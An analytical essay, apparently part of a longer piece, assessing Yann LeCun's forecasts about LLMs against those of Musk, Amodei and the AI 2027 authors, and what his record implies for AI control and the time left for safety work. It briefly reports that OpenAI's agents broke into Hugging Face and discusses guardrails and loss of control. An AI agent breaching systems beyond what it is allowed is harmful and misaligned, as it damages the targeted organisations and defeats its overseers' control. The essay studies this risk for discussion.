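LeCun was right about reliability. He wrote in his slides that LLMs were bad at giving factual and consistent answers and at "behaving properly", and both weaknesses have outlasted the weakness in mathematics. At Davos in January 2025, he called current AI "not very controllable", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. In an interview there in January 2026, he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster", according to a summary of the interview, and six months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

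This was a good forecast, better than those of many people selling agents at the time. But he got part of the mechanism wrong. The attack was dangerous because the agents were so capable. A system that couldn't plan or use tools would have been much easier to contain.

There is also some dispute about who saw the problem first. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised LeCun for years, claims that LeCun accused him in 2019 of fighting a rearguard battle against language models, then later made the same criticisms without mentioning him. Marcus is a rival, but his account is consistent with a change in LeCun's emphasis. In 2022 LeCun was still calling self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by filling in missing parts of its data, the best shot at intelligence. LLMs are its greatest success, and he deserves credit for promoting it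 early. When Fridman suggested to him in 2024 that his arguments would not have predicted how well LLMs work, LeCun pointed to the success of self-supervised learning and admitted that the gains from making the models larger had surprised him.

His forecasts about the physical world have held so far. In 2023 he said that AI could pass the bar exam but not load a dishwasher, which a 10-year-old can learn to do in 10 minutes, and that AI would not reach human-level intelligence until it could (Citi Newsroom). In October 2026 he could still say that no robot matched a 10-year-old and no car could drive itself everywhere without help.

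Loading a dishwasher is a reasonable test of human-level intelligence, but it is nearly useless as a test of danger, because none of the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done a physical chore like clearing a table.

LeCun's claim that machines learn much less efficiently than people should be split into two comparisons, one of text and one of total data. LLMs read far more text than any person could: their training text would take a person 170,000 years to read, according to his 2024 slides. But LeCun also argues that a child takes in more data than an LLM, through the eyes. In the same slides, he multiplied 16,000 waking hours by 20 megabytes a second to get 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four, about 50 times what an LLM had seen. A blogger who checked the figures found an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity only about a tenth as large, and added that the useful information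 was probably far less than the raw total. By the 2025 debate, LeCun's figure for the child was about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same as for the largest LLMs. The gap closed partly because the models' training data grew and partly because he lowered his estimate for the child.

That comparison also concerns training. Learning a new task quickly after training is a different ability, and LLMs have improved a great deal at it. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. I think his claim about training data has held so far, while his claim about learning new tasks is undecided, with the evidence moving against him.

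His main forecast, which he gave at Davos in January 2026 according to Fortune (2026), is that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed. The forecast is undecided and may stay so, because people disagree about what an LLM is. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes a narrower version, that nobody will get there "by just training on text". That could easily be true, but the leading models already learn from images and from trial and error.

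LeCun has made two other forecasts with dates. In January 2025 he expected a new kind of AI architecture within three to five years, after which nobody "in their right mind" would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system (AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025)). That period ends in January 2030, and nearly two years in, the leading systems all still have an LLM at their centre. In September 2026 he said that superhuman intelligence would not appear within three years, a forecast that can be checked in September 2029.

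### Forecasters who expected faster progress

People who predict rapid progress have also been wrong. Elon Musk guessed that an AI smarter than any one human would exist by the end of 2025, and on any ordinary reading that guess failed. Marcus counts it among the hype of the period in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*.

Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. His own company, Anthropic, uses AI more heavily than almost any other, and it put the AI-written share of its merged code at a little over 80% in May 2026. He missed the deadline, but he was right about the direction and probably not many months early for Anthropic.

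At Davos in January 2026 he went further. Fortune reports that he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. He also said that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. As of December 2026, the first forecast has about a month left and will almost certainly fail. Writing most of the code has turned out to be quite different from doing a developer's whole job. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision.

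*AI 2027* is a more careful forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published it in April 2025 as a scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and then greatly speed up AI research. They presented the date as plausible but quite uncertain. The scenario's central events are not yet due, so its accuracy is undecided, but AI has improved fast enough that it does not look absurd. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If 2027 ends without AI systems that can replace the best programmers, the scenario will have been too fast and should be judged by the same standard as other missed forecasts.

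The optimists about capability have tended to set dates that were too early, while LeCun more often said that a whole class of systems could not do something that such systems later did. Missing a date by a year or two is usually the smaller error, because the forecaster's account of how things work can still be right.

Both sides also have a financial stake. Amodei's company sells LLMs, and LeCun chairs a company whose value depends on demand for an alternative to LLMs.

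### Whether poor forecasts make him less credible about control

Critics often argue that LeCun was wrong about what LLMs could do, so nobody should trust him when he says AI will stay under control. Sometimes this is a good argument.

A failed forecast is the strongest evidence against a claim about control when the claim uses the forecast as a premise. The Decoder reports that in the 2025 debate, LeCun argued that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan. If they can, his argument fails, however reliable he is in general. His conclusion may still be true for other reasons, such as the models not being capable enough in other ways, but he would have to give those reasons.

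A weaker version applies when he offers a judgement with little argument behind it, such as his estimate that AI is about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner is to blow up. There is no calculation to check, so we have to rely on his judgement, which makes his record on related questions relevant.

Suppose we start out thinking an expert is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. The expert then gets three of five forecasts wrong. A good judge would rarely do so badly, so the chance that the expert is one falls from 50% to about 2.5%. The chance that the expert's next forecast is right is now about 51%.

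But 51% is close to a coin toss, so the expert's opinion is almost no evidence either way. Anyone who concludes from LeCun's mistakes that AI *will* escape control is assuming that he is reliably wrong.

The calculation also assumes that forecasting LLMs and judging control require the same skill, and that the five forecasts are a fair sample of LeCun's record. The skills overlap, but he could misjudge how far text prediction would go and still understand control engineering well. The sample may be skewed because his worst predictions circulate widely online, while few people share the ones about reliability, which came true.

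His longer record is better than his recent one. In the mid-2000s, most computer vision researchers preferred hand-designed methods to the neural networks he had developed. In the 2022 interview, he said there was too little data at the time for his networks to outperform those methods. They did so once larger datasets and faster chips arrived, and most researchers in the field changed their minds. He has some reason to be patient, having already been right when nearly everyone disagreed with him, but that experience may also have taught him to discount criticism more than he should.

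LeCun's forecasting record adds little to the assessment of an argument that others can examine. His claim that a planner with fixed guardrails can't break them depends on whether designers can write the limits down and whether the world model predicts violations correctly. Neither condition depends on his record, so rejecting the design because he was wrong about mathematics would be a fallacy.

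His misjudgment of LLMs partly weakens his prediction that developers would refuse to build a system they can't control. The prediction is mostly about how companies will behave, and being wrong about LLMs is little evidence about that. But it also depends on somebody recognising in time that a system has become dangerous. A researcher who is sure that LLMs can't plan will tend to recognise this late, and so will a company that takes his advice.

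The same rules apply to people who warn about AI. Musk's failed forecast is no reason to think AI is safe, and Amodei's wrong forecast about programmers doesn't refute his warnings about loss of control. It does give us less reason to accept his dates on trust, including his dates for when AI will become dangerous.

### How faster progress shortens the time available

The missed forecasts also bear on how much time there is to make AI safe. Finding and repairing faults takes time, and so does replacing LLMs with a safer design. If capabilities grow faster than expected, there is less time for both. This inference doesn't depend on anyone's credibility, so it holds even if LeCun's critics also misjudged how fast capabilities would grow.

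Say it takes six months to understand a serious failure, repair it and check the repair. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models will be able to handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the end of that period, or 2.8 times as long if it doubles every four months. The engineers will have checked their repair on a system well behind the one in use. The Comet's redesign took four years. At the faster rate, the time horizon would double 12 times in four years, growing by a factor of about 4,000.

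Replacing LLMs is likely to take much longer than six months. LeCun expects a new architecture to emerge between 2028 and 2030, and somebody would still have to turn it into products and persuade companies to switch. He is more cautious about human-level intelligence. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path, according to *Yann LeCun Declares LLMs a 'Dead End' for Human-Level AI*.

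In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus supports LeCun's decision to leave Meta and try something new, but expects the new approach to fall short. He argues that JEPA has produced only a handful of unremarkable papers after years of work by a fairly large team, and that it is another opaque neural network poorly suited to reasoning. He thinks a world model needs explicit knowledge about objects, people and causes that the system can look up directly. If Marcus is right, a controllable replacement will take even longer to arrive.

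If the length of task that LLM agents can complete half the time keeps doubling every four months, from 16 hours in March 2026, they would complete half of the tasks that take a person a working month by about April 2027, and half of those that take a working year by the middle of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the dates would be early 2028 and the spring of 2030. These dates are rough, because they extend the trend beyond the range where METR considers its measurements reliable, and they describe only software tasks with clear goals. But even on the slower schedule, agents could be doing months of skilled work on their own before LeCun's alternative is ready.

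LeCun's answer is that he thinks LLMs will stall well short of human intelligence, so anything capable of a catastrophe will have to use the new architecture. If he is right, no system that dangerous can be built before the controllable design exists. But Alliancy's reporter noticed that the systems to worry about would then be the ones LeCun himself wants to build. He would need working guardrails by the time his world models succeed, and he has said that how to design those guardrails is not a solved problem.

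The answer also holds only if great harm requires superhuman AI. A system can break into a hospital's or power company's network without general intelligence, and OpenAI already rates Astra at its highest risk level for cyberattacks.

Fast progress can also help safety in some ways. More capable models can look for flaws in software and sandboxes, and they could help LeCun's company write its code. If AI speeds up research on control as much as research on capability, control might keep pace. For now, this means relying on LLMs, which LeCun considers uncontrollable, to help make their successors safe. Companies can also choose to slow down, as several did in 2026, though so far only for weeks or months.

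The trend may also slow down on its own. Every failed forecast of rapid progress leaves more time to fulfill the assurances, so Musk's missed forecast helps LeCun here, though it doesn't help LeCun's argument about guardrails in the same way.

This matters even if rapid progress is uncertain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous LLM-based systems arrive before a safer design can replace them, and that the safeguards around LLMs would hold in half of those cases. That leaves a 15% chance of a serious failure, even if the new design works perfectly. Someone more confident in LeCun's forecasts might lower the first figure to 3%, and the chance of failure would then be 1.5%, still far higher than the risk people accept from an airliner.
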